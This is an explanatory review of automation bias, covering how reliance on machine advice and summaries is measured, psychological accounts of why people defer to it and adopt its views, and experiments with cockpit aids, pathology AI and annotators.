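# Automation bias in decision support: how people come to adopt machine-suggested summaries and consensus views

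## What automation bias is and how adoption is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated aid's output too much weight and to search too little for evidence against it. For example, a town planner has 300 letters about a proposal to close a street to cars, and a language model condenses them into one page. According to the summary, residents, including shopkeepers, support the closure and worry mostly about deliveries. The planner reads the summary, opens a few letters and recommends the closure, with vans allowed in the morning. A month later, she tells a colleague that deliveries were the only real difficulty, and she remembers working this out from the letters herself.

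If the page is accurate, she has saved a day's reading and lost nothing. But suppose forty of the letters came from residents who cannot walk far and need a car at the door, and the page leaves them out. She misses the problem because the aid did not flag it, which is an omission error. Suppose also that she opened a letter from the shopkeepers' association opposing the closure, but still reported the shopkeepers as supporters, as the page did. That is a commission error, because she acted on wrong advice although contrary evidence was available.

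The term comes from research on cockpit automation that Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on part of that work, counts two lapses as commission errors: following a directive without checking it against anything else, and following it despite seeing contradictory information. Newer definitions lean towards the second. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The older, wider definition fits summaries better, because the contrary evidence is usually in the pages the reader used the summary to avoid reading.

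Researchers disagree about how closely complacency is related to automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to divided attention, which occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one. A planner who never checks the automated output because she has six other files to deal with is complacent in this sense. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Romeo and Conti report that some researchers emphasise the different causes of complacency and automation bias, while others see a shared mechanism. They use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is worth keeping where a study can draw it, but an omission error alone does not show whether complacency or automation bias produced it.

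Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause (people rely on the aid too much, so they should be trained to rely on it less) when several mechanisms can produce the same error. The objection is fair, and the safest answer is to use the term only for a count of the cases in which people followed the aid when it was wrong.

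### One hundred cases

These measures are easiest to calculate when the aid gives yes-or-no answers. Suppose the planner's office also has an aid that checks 100 applications for breaches of the building code and is right about 85 of them. The planner follows 83 of the 85 right answers and 12 of the 15 wrong ones, so her agreement with the aid is 95%. Because there are only two possible answers, she is right whenever she rejects a wrong one, and her accuracy is 83 plus 3, or 86%. Her overreliance, the share of wrong answers that she follows, is 12 out of 15, or 80%. Her underreliance, the share of right answers that she rejects, is 2 out of 85, or a little over 2%.

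If she scores 80% working alone, the aid has raised her score by six points, even though she follows four out of five of its mistakes. Skitka found the same combination in a flight simulation. Students with an aid handled an average of 88.67 of 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for students without one, but those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong directives.

Agreement alone is a poor measure of any of this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right two thirds of the time and users who follow it two thirds of the time. The users' accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong answers and 33.3% if they reject only right ones. The planner's range is narrower because she rejects only five answers, but 95% agreement would still fit any accuracy from 80% to 90%.

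The 80% overreliance figure has a gap of its own. Some of those 12 mistakes she might have made without any aid. To find out, a researcher has to collect her answer before she sees the aid's. Suppose her unaided score of 80% holds equally for the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong. These counts then fit all the totals, with the outcome names that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

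| Aid's answer | Her first answer | Her final answer | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 68 | no reliance visible |
| right | wrong | right | 15 | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 9 | incorrect AI reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 3 | correct self-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | no reliance visible |

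With the aid, she corrected 15 wrong answers and gave up 9 right ones, for a net gain of six points. In 71 cases, her first answer already matched the aid's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from such cases, so only the other 29 show how she treats the aid.

The same behavior by the planner gives three different overreliance rates, depending on the formula. Counting every wrong output that she ended up agreeing with gives 12 out of 15, or 80%. Leaving out the three cases that she had wrong from the start gives 9 out of 12, or 75%. The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides the 9 by all 29 initial disagreements, which gives 31%. Comparing overreliance rates between studies therefore requires checking the denominator first. The share of wrong outputs followed is the simplest of these rates, and the only one that a researcher can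 compute without knowing the person's first answer.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three possible signs of excessive reliance, and she shows only the first, which is an acceptance rate (95%) above the aid's accuracy (85%). The second is accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones, but she accepts 80% of the wrong ones and 98% of the right ones. The third makes the same comparison, but counts only wrong suggestions where she would have been right alone (she accepts 75%) and right suggestions where she would have been wrong alone (she accepts 88%). She can therefore tell good advice from bad to some degree, but not well enough to catch most of the aid's errors.

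Studies measure adoption inconsistently. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported accuracy, 8 reported agreement and 13 reported some overreliance rate. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected a participant's first answer before showing the advice. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these figures make research practice look better than it is.

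### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can go part of the way towards the advice. Researchers study this with the judge–advisor system, a procedure in which a person makes an estimate, sees a recommendation and then estimates again. The standard measure is the share of the distance that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

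Say the planner guesses that 40% of the letters support the closure. The aid's figure is 60%, and she settles on 55%. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the aid, and a value of 1 would mean she adopted its figure.

A shift of 0.75 is large by the usual standard. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical mean at 0.3, so people mostly favour their own first judgment. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found shifts of 32% when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

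Means of this kind can mislead. A mean of 0.3 could come from someone who moves three tenths of the way toward the advice every time, or from someone who ignores it in seven cases out of ten and adopts it fully in the other three. Love and colleagues recount that Soll and Larrick plotted the individual values and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests a mixture of habits. In Love and colleagues' own experiment, however, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange pixels over many trials, and a simple averaging model described most of them best. The difference matters for studying adoption because only people who adopt advice fully end up with exactly the machine's answer.

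The formula has some practical limits. It breaks down when the advice equals the first estimate, since the denominator is then zero; the researchers behind *Belief Revision and Delusions* had to drop 2.33% of their answers for this reason. Occasionally people overshoot the advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives about 6% of cases as the figure in the literature and follows the common practice of setting those values to 1. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix. That version would give the planner 1.33, and would divide by zero for anyone who stood firm.)

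The formula also omits the true value, so the planner's weight of advice is 0.75 whether or not the aid improved her estimate. If 58% of the letters support the closure, moving from 40 to 55 brought her closer to the real share. If the real share is 42%, she was nearly right at first, and following the aid made her estimate worse.

### Four levels of adoption

Agreement rates and weights of advice both record answers that people give while they can see the aid's output. The planner may have followed the aid because it was late on a Friday, or moved to 55 as a polite compromise with a figure she half believed. Neither measure captures what she would answer next month without the aid, or whose idea she would take that answer to be. Conversely, a planner who rejects the recommended closure may still come away convinced that the dispute is about deliveries, though a count of her decisions would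 score her as unaffected.

Asking people how much they trust an aid does not reliably show how they use it. Love and colleagues cite several studies in which stated trust did not match actual behaviour. In one of them, which involved a conversational bot, the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". It helps to separate four things that a person can do with a suggested view and to measure each in its own way.

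**Acting on it.** The planner recommends the closure. The right way to measure this is to compare her choices with her own first answers or with the choices of people who worked without the aid. The 100 cases concern only this level, as does most research on overreliance.

The planner expresses the view when she writes in her memo that deliveries are the residents' main concern. To measure this, researchers need the text and judges who rate the position it takes without knowing which summary, if any, the writer saw. The rating isn't evidence that she believes what she wrote, because she may have copied a convenient sentence or written what her department wanted to read. If a machine drafted part of the memo, she may simply have left its sentence in.

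Testing whether a reader privately holds the view in a summary takes a later survey, with the aid switched off and no colleague or manager watching. The study also needs either a record of what the reader thought beforehand or a comparison group that never saw the summary. The delay matters because a reader surveyed after ten minutes may only be repeating the last thing they saw, an explanation that is much weaker after a month. Expressed and private opinions can shift together, but showing this requires measuring each separately. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment on writing with a chatbot in which both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions shifted towards the model's.

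The planner does not recognise that her view came from the summary and believes she got it from the letters. Researchers can ask what influenced her, whether the summary changed her mind and which points she reached by herself. They can learn little from her answers without comparing them with a measured shift in her view, because if the summary did not move her, she is right to deny its influence. That comparison is rarely possible for a single planner, since nobody knows what she would have thought without the summary, but it is possible for a group. If readers of the summary hold clearly different views from similar people who never saw it, and most of those readers report no influence, many of them must be wrong about where their opinion came from.

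Someone can act on a view without ever holding it, or hold one for years without having occasion to act on it, so each level of adoption needs its own evidence.

There is also often no correct answer to compare against above the level of action. Raees and Papangelis note that nearly all the established measures assume a fixed right answer to accept or reject, which machine-generated text often lacks. A view about what matters most in a street closure isn't right or wrong in the way that a finding on a breach of the building code is. And a reader who moves towards an accurate summary has learned something. Before researchers call a shift automation bias, they therefore need an independent way to judge how much weight the summary deserved. They can plant a known error in it, or give two groups opposite summaries of the same file. If both groups move towards what they read, at least one of them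 has given its summary too much weight.

Source recognition is the hardest of the four to test. The closest existing design comes from research on ordinary advice. In some trials, *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* attributed to participants an opinion they had not given, presented another opinion as advice, and measured how far people moved from the answer attributed to them. An equivalent test for the planner would put a claim from the AI summary among her own notes and see whether she defends it as hers.

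## Explanations of why people defer to machine advice

The planner opened the shopkeepers' letter but still wrongly reported them as supporters. She may have skimmed it to save time, or read it properly but trusted the software's summary more. She may have been thinking about another file. The summary may have shaped her first impression so strongly that one letter barely changed it, or she may have thought nobody would blame her for repeating what the office's own software produced. These explanations all fit the same mistake but call for different remedies. For example, a faster way to look up letters would help if she was trying to save time, but not if she was avoiding blame.

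### Effort and trust

Early research mainly explained deference to machines as a way to save effort. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as errors that result from using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and the definition assumes that people are "cognitive misers" who think no more about a decision than they have to. On this view, people may defer to an aid they don't think highly of, simply because using it is quicker than reading the material themselves.

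Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, contrast a cognitive-heuristic account, in which people defer to save effort, with an overtrust account, in which they defer because they believe the aid is more capable than it is. People who are saving effort don't look at contrary evidence, whereas people who trust the aid too much may look at it, understand it and follow the aid anyway.

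Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, make the effort account more precise. People weigh the costs and benefits of relying on the aid against those of engaging with the task, either by doing it alone or by verifying the aid's answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes engaging with the task easier, so one that takes as long to follow as the task itself should have no effect.

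Trust in a machine seems to work differently from the wish to save effort. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. If people deferred to machines only to save effort, there would be no obvious reason to expect this increase in trust.

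A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues gives stronger evidence that people don't defer to machine advice only to save effort. Players studied a partner's past choices, judged whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among those who thought the partner very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Saving effort can hardly explain the difference, because these players had already formed a judgment and a label does not make advice easier to check.

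Skitka's experiments suggest that the reason people defer depends partly on how easily they can obtain the relevant information. In earlier work, where all of it was easy to obtain, a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience to wrong recommendations. The link was weak in a study from 2000, and Skitka and colleagues argue that vigilance and effort matter more when information is harder to obtain. The information in three hundred letters is hard to obtain in this sense, so effort probably matters more with a summary of them than with a warning light next to the gauge it refers to.

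People's stated trust in a machine is related to their behaviour, though it may be an unreliable guide to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between scores on a trust scale and following an AI's recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. One participant's comment also shows how trust can determine whether people check the AI's claims: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

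Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would see their mistakes. This explains why they chose to ask AI, but they might still have rejected its wrong answers.

### Attention, anchoring and blame

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends partly on the same attentional processes as complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. If they are right, a planner using a decision aid should make more mistakes when she also has to attend to other files, even if her trust in the aid and the time needed to check it stay the same.

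Automation bias does not require competing tasks, however. Romeo and Conti cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in single tasks too, and linked it more closely to cognitive load, especially the difficulty of verifying the aid's output. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose almost the opposite of the overload explanation. They argue that attentional capacity shrinks when people have too little to do. On their theory, a planner with one file and a reliable aid could miss as much as a planner with seven files. Skitka narrowed the possible explanations a little by comparing identical events with and without an aid, and concluded that the omission errors came from having the aid and not from general complacency.

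Anchoring can affect people even when they don't trust the aid and are paying attention. A planner who reads that 60% of the letters support a proposed closure may check a sample and adjust from 60% instead of forming her own estimate from scratch. Anchoring makes the distinctive prediction that, with the same letters and the same aid, her estimate will be closer to 60% if she sees the figure before she samples than if she sees it afterwards. A related explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and remember what fits an existing belief. Romeo and Conti note that it can lead people to rely too much on an aid that agrees with them and too little on one that could correct them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion reduced scrutiny of its reasoning. A planner who already favours the closure may therefore adopt the summary's reasons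 along with its recommendation.

People may also defer to machine advice to avoid blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. In the United States, physicians who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs, may be flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such deference as automation bias, since it comes from institutional incentives, but a researcher who measures only agreement could not tell the two apart. If people defer in order to shift responsibility, they should follow the aid on paper without changing their private opinion.

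Accountability can also reduce deference to machine advice. Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. This fits the responsibility account, but it fits the effort account equally well, because accountability makes checking worth the effort.

### What is wrong with deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the aid without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person has paid attention to that evidence and follows the aid anyway. Evidence is accessible if someone in that role could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. Under this definition, a planner who follows the aid when she has 300 letters to read would not be biased if she had one hour, but would be if she had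 a free week.

They treat the weak form as negligence. They focus mainly on the strong form, which they describe as epistemic deference, or treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of whose judgment it is. They object to it on two moral grounds.

One explanation concerns autonomy. A radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient who has smoked heavily and judges that it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the system has classified it as benign. He is acting against his own belief, so on one common view of autonomy he is not governing himself. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this account fails if the radiologist is unsure and sincerely thinks the system knows better, because his action then follows from his beliefs. For such cases they look at the pattern over time, since someone who repeatedly abandons correct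 judgments without lowering their trust in the system is no longer revising their beliefs properly. They also blame working conditions. Staff who have to justify every departure from the system in writing, and whose skills fade through disuse, may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

The objection that deferring can breach a duty applies to high-stakes decisions, where a human who reviews the system's output owes the affected person a justification based on the case. For example, the system's general reliability is not a reason based on the particular features of a patient's nodule. Jovchevski and colleagues even say that an error by a deferring human is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with explicit authority to decide.

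This complaint is persuasive where the human has evidence about the case that the aid lacks. It is much less persuasive where the aid's record is the best evidence available, since most patients would presumably prefer an accurate diagnosis to a well-justified one. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify at all or within a reasonable time. How persuasive the complaint is therefore depends on how often following the aid would be a mistake.

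### When deferring is reasonable

Suppose a new colleague of the planner's checks the same building applications as the aid. Alone, he is right 70% of the time, and the aid is right 85% of the time. Half of the applications breach the code, and each of the two is equally accurate on breaches and non-breaches. Their errors are independent, so he is no more likely to be wrong on the applications that the aid gets wrong. These are the results for 1,000 applications:

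| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague right | 595 | 105 |
| Colleague wrong | 255 | 45 |

He and the aid disagree on 360 applications, and the aid is right on 255 of them, or 71%. If he knows nothing else about a case, he should go with the aid whenever they disagree. A study that measured overreliance as the share of wrong outputs he followed would then put his at 100%, although no other simple rule would make him right more often.

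He and the aid agree on 640 applications and are both wrong on 45 of those, or 7%. When they disagree, the aid is wrong 29% of the time. His own reading is therefore useful even if he never overrules the aid, because he can use it to tell which answers to doubt.

If the colleague sees the aid's answer first and merely echoes it, they agree on all 1,000 applications and 150 of the answers are wrong. The risk of error is back at 15%, because their agreement adds no information. A manager who mistakes the matching verdicts for independent checks will put the risk at 7%, less than half the true figure. If the colleague echoes the aid half the time and judges independently the other half, the true risk is about 12%.

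Their judgments may not be independent even when he doesn't echo the aid, because a badly drawn plan can cause both to err. In the extreme case, he would, working alone, also get wrong every application that the aid gets wrong. They would then agree on 850 applications and be wrong on 150 of those, or 18%, so agreement would slightly raise the probability that the aid is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about how an authority's word should affect a person's own reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes the "pre-emption thesis", that an authority's word replaces one's own weighing of the evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out a "total evidence" view, that the AI's output is one contributing reason among others. The example favours total evidence. A colleague who stops weighing the evidence himself can no longer distinguish between 7% and 29%. He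 will also know some cases unusually well. If he measured the fire exit himself and has a 95% chance of being right about it, a contrary answer from the aid has only a 23% chance of being right.

The aid's overall accuracy can also be the wrong measure to rely on in a particular case. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks, with little confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. The scoring system rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer defers because the system is usually accurate, although he knows that its data underrepresent people with irregular work. If his decision proves wrong, the researchers call it biased regardless of how confident he was.

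The arithmetic supports only part of this. If the system is right about such applicants 60% of the time and the officer is right 70% of the time, the system is right in only 39% of their disagreements, and he should keep to his own view. If he is right only 55% of the time, the system is right in 55% of their disagreements, and he does better to defer. So his confidence matters if it tracks his accuracy. One bad outcome doesn't show that he was biased.

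**Time spent checking.** Suppose that a full check takes 20 minutes and always finds the right answer, and that an undetected error leads to three hours of rework. Checking saves time on average when the probability of an error times 180 minutes is more than 20 minutes. When the colleague and the aid disagree, the expected loss from following the aid is over 50 minutes, so a check is worthwhile. When they have independently agreed, the expected loss is about 13 minutes, so a check isn't worthwhile. If the colleague has only echoed the aid, the expected loss is 27 minutes and a check is worthwhile, but anyone who mistakes the colleague's agreement for an independent opinion will skip it.

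Most of the explanations describe how this comparison can go wrong. A tired person overestimates the 20 minutes, and a trusting one treats the 15% as 2%. Someone with six other files never makes the comparison. If the applicant has to do the rework and the colleague has to do the check, the colleague loses nothing by skipping it. Anchoring is the exception because it can distort the result even after the colleague has decided to check.

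### How a borrowed view comes to feel like one's own

So far this explains why the planner followed the summary, but not why she later remembered its point about deliveries as her own. Part of the answer may be that the summary reported what other people thought. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two ways a group can influence a person. People may shift towards a group's view because the group may be right, which is informational influence, or to fit in or avoid disapproval, which is normative influence.

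If the planner thinks that 300 residents probably know what matters on their street, the influence is informational, and her private opinion should change. If she just doesn't want to be the one official who disagrees with the public, the influence is normative, and she will write what the summary reports but keep her own opinion. A suggested consensus can influence her in both ways, even when she reads it alone, because she may care about the residents' approval though not the machine's.

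Three psychological theories go further and explain how following a view could lead to owning it.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people with weak or unclear attitudes infer them from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Suppose a planner with no opinion about deliveries writes a memo naming them as the main concern. When someone asks her about it a month later, she concludes from the memo that she must believe this. The effect should be strongest for people who started without a view, and weak if they know that somebody else dictated what they wrote.

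Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people are uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their views, and may change their views to reduce the discomfort. Suppose the planner privately worried more about residents who cannot walk far, but signed the memo anyway. She cannot unsign it, so she may change her view instead. In an experiment that Festinger published with James Carlsmith in 1959, students told the next participant that a tedious task had been enjoyable. Those paid $1 to say so later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20, apparently because $20 was a good enough reason to lie. By the same logic, a planner whose department orders her to use the summary should change her mind less than one who chose to use it, because the order gives her an excuse.

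*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) distinguishes item memory, which is knowing that one has encountered an idea before, from source memory, which is knowing where, when and how. In the standard account of source monitoring, people infer the source rather than retrieve it as a stored label. They rely on features of the memory such as perceptual detail, place, feeling, and traces of the thinking that produced the idea.

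This could easily mislead the planner. She read the summary and the letters on the same screen on the same afternoon. She then worked out for herself that vans could come in the morning, and her memory of that effort now makes the whole idea seem like her own. *The AI Memory Gap* notes that people claim one another's ideas after brainstorming together. Text that all looks alike should also make sources harder to tell apart. Unlike dissonance, a source error requires no conflict or public commitment. It explains why she credits herself with the point about deliveries, but not why she accepted it.

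### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Deference should fall when | Little should change when |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | checking gets quicker, or errors cost the person more | the advice carries an expert's label instead of an AI's |
| Too much trust | the person sees how often the aid fails | contrary evidence moves into plain view |
| Divided attention | competing tasks disappear | the aid's reputation changes |
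| Anchoring | the person answers before seeing the advice | the advice carries a different label |
| Shifted responsibility | the person alone answers for the result | the aid becomes more accurate |

Many changes to a procedure affect several of these causes at once. Making people answer before they see the machine's advice removes the anchor, but it also makes them put in effort and restores an independent second opinion. A fall in overreliance would show that the step works, but not why. The same is true of the reflection prompts that Jovchevski and colleagues recommend.

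Records of what people looked at help more. If the planner never opened the shopkeepers' letter, she cannot have weighed and rejected it. If she did open it, she may have weighed and rejected it, or she may have looked without taking it in. Jovchevski and colleagues report Parasuraman's observation that there is little evidence on which of these happens in commission errors. A researcher could ask her afterwards what the letter said. If she remembers that the shopkeepers were opposed but still reported them as supporters, inattention is an unlikely explanation.

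Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested several of these predictions. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, and distinguish this from handing a discrete task to a tool such as a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which has tempting wrong answers. Some could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with having no chatbot, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

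The pattern persisted under time pressure and when people were paid for correct answers and given feedback on each one, though payment and feedback may have weakened it. If avoiding effort fully explained the pattern, payment and feedback should have had a larger effect. The pattern was stronger in people who trusted AI more and in people who enjoy effortful thinking less, which gives some support to both main explanations, trust and effort.

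These accuracy figures are not enough to show "surrender". Someone who follows a chatbot because they reasonably expect it to be better at puzzles will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, just as the colleague with the building applications does. Shaw himself says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that using AI need not be irrational, and that the experiments used structured reasoning tasks and do not map everyday use. More worryingly, chatbot users became more confident even when they made errors. People who gain confidence from an answer they have copied are treating the copy as independent confirmation, and they have less reason to check it.

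Testing the planner later without the aid would further distinguish these explanations. If she was only saving effort, distracted or avoiding blame, her later judgments should resemble those of someone who never used the aid. If she came to believe the summary, her judgments should still favor its conclusions. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, cite an experiment in which people continued to reproduce an AI's bias when they later made judgments without it, which saving effort alone cannot explain.

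## Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

A person who makes a mistake while using an aid might have made it anyway. To find out how many mistakes the aid causes, researchers choose some cases in advance, make the aid give wrong advice or none on them, and compare its users with people who handle the same cases without it. For example, a planning department could give twenty planners 300 letters from residents, along with a summary that omits the forty residents who need a car at the door, and give twenty other planners only the letters. If twelve planners in the first group and four in the second overlook those residents, the summary probably caused about eight of the twelve oversights, since about four would be expected without it.

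Few experiments follow this design fully. Some have no unaided group, and others rely on a real system's own errors instead of planting them. Nearly all measure only the first level of adoption, which is acting on a view.

### Cockpit simulations

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. The participants were 80 students, half of whom had an automated monitoring aid. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving circle, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. According to Skitka's report to NASA, which evidently describes the same experiment, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that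 the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce. Students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions; nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but her averages give 59%. The 65% seems to have strayed in from the other result.)

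Her averages also show where the aid helped and where it hurt. The figures for the last two kinds of event follow by subtraction:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, users responded correctly to about 11 more events when it worked and about 6 fewer when it failed. Per event, that is a gain of 0.13 correct responses when it worked and a loss of 0.52 when it failed, so the aid would stop helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five. This estimate is rough because it assumes that students would treat a worse aid in the same way, and because Skitka scored the unannounced events leniently, counting any reaction as a sign that the student had noticed.

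The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but their average estimate was about 81%. Those who thought it had given more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44, though Skitka's text describes the relationship the wrong way round). This correlation is hard to interpret, because a student who notices a wrong instruction both avoids following it and counts it as one of the aid's mistakes.

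Skitka then tested whether a second person would reduce errors. She compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring and also did multiplication problems. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. A second person who relies on the aid adds no independent check, as with the colleague who repeated the aid's verdicts on building applications.

Students in a simplified simulator may not behave like professionals. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used pilots who already flew with computerised displays. According to Aviation Today, they flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and at one point the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could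 confirm a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier and colleagues report that when pilots described how they had decided what to do about a false engine fire, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Some of them may have thought they had seen other signs of fire. The same false memory appeared in a later simulation with two-person crews, also after a false engine fire.

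These false memories are the closest the cockpit research comes to the fourth level of adoption, in which people fail to recognise where a view came from. A pilot who recalls a gauge reading that confirmed the alert attributes to his instruments information that came only from the alert. The finding does not show when the memory formed. He may have misread the panel at the time, or he may have filled in the reading later because a competent pilot would have had one. Either possibility is a serious problem for studies that rely on asking people what they checked. Similarly, the planner could sincerely report that several letters mentioned deliveries when only the summary did.

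The engine-fire test had no group without the alert system. In an experiment by other researchers, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect, unlike in Skitka's work with students. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. But the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

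### Pathologists and an aid that made its own mistakes

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recruited 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. The percentage matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. If a pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

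The researchers used a working image-recognition model and planted no errors in its output. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. These were the kind of mistakes a real system makes, but the researchers could not choose where they occurred.

With the aid, the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14.4 points to 12.0. To count automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold that decides whether one common sequencing method is usable. In 67 of the 560 aided judgments, an expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38.

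Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 judgments and report an automation bias rate of 7%, which they note fits the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in a 2012 review of medical studies. Skitka's 65% is much higher, but it is a share of only the wrong instructions, whereas the 560 judgments include every case in which the AI was right and could not have misled the expert. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the judgments, or 140, the experts abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in at least 27% of those.

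The rate could also be too high. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same expert may well say 23% one week and 27% two weeks later with no AI involved. A control group that judged the images twice without AI help would have shown how many of the 38 changes came from this variation.

The same gap affects the study's evidence of anchoring. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44, which Rosbach and colleagues read as a moderate pull towards the AI. Some of that 0.44 would appear even if the experts had ignored the AI. Their second estimates and the AI's both track the true percentage, so the two would be correlated even after accounting for the experts' noisy first estimates.

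### Annotators checking an AI's figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value "according to the AI", and marked each value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with the same kind of data. The International AI Safety Report 2026 includes the experiment in its evidence on automation bias.

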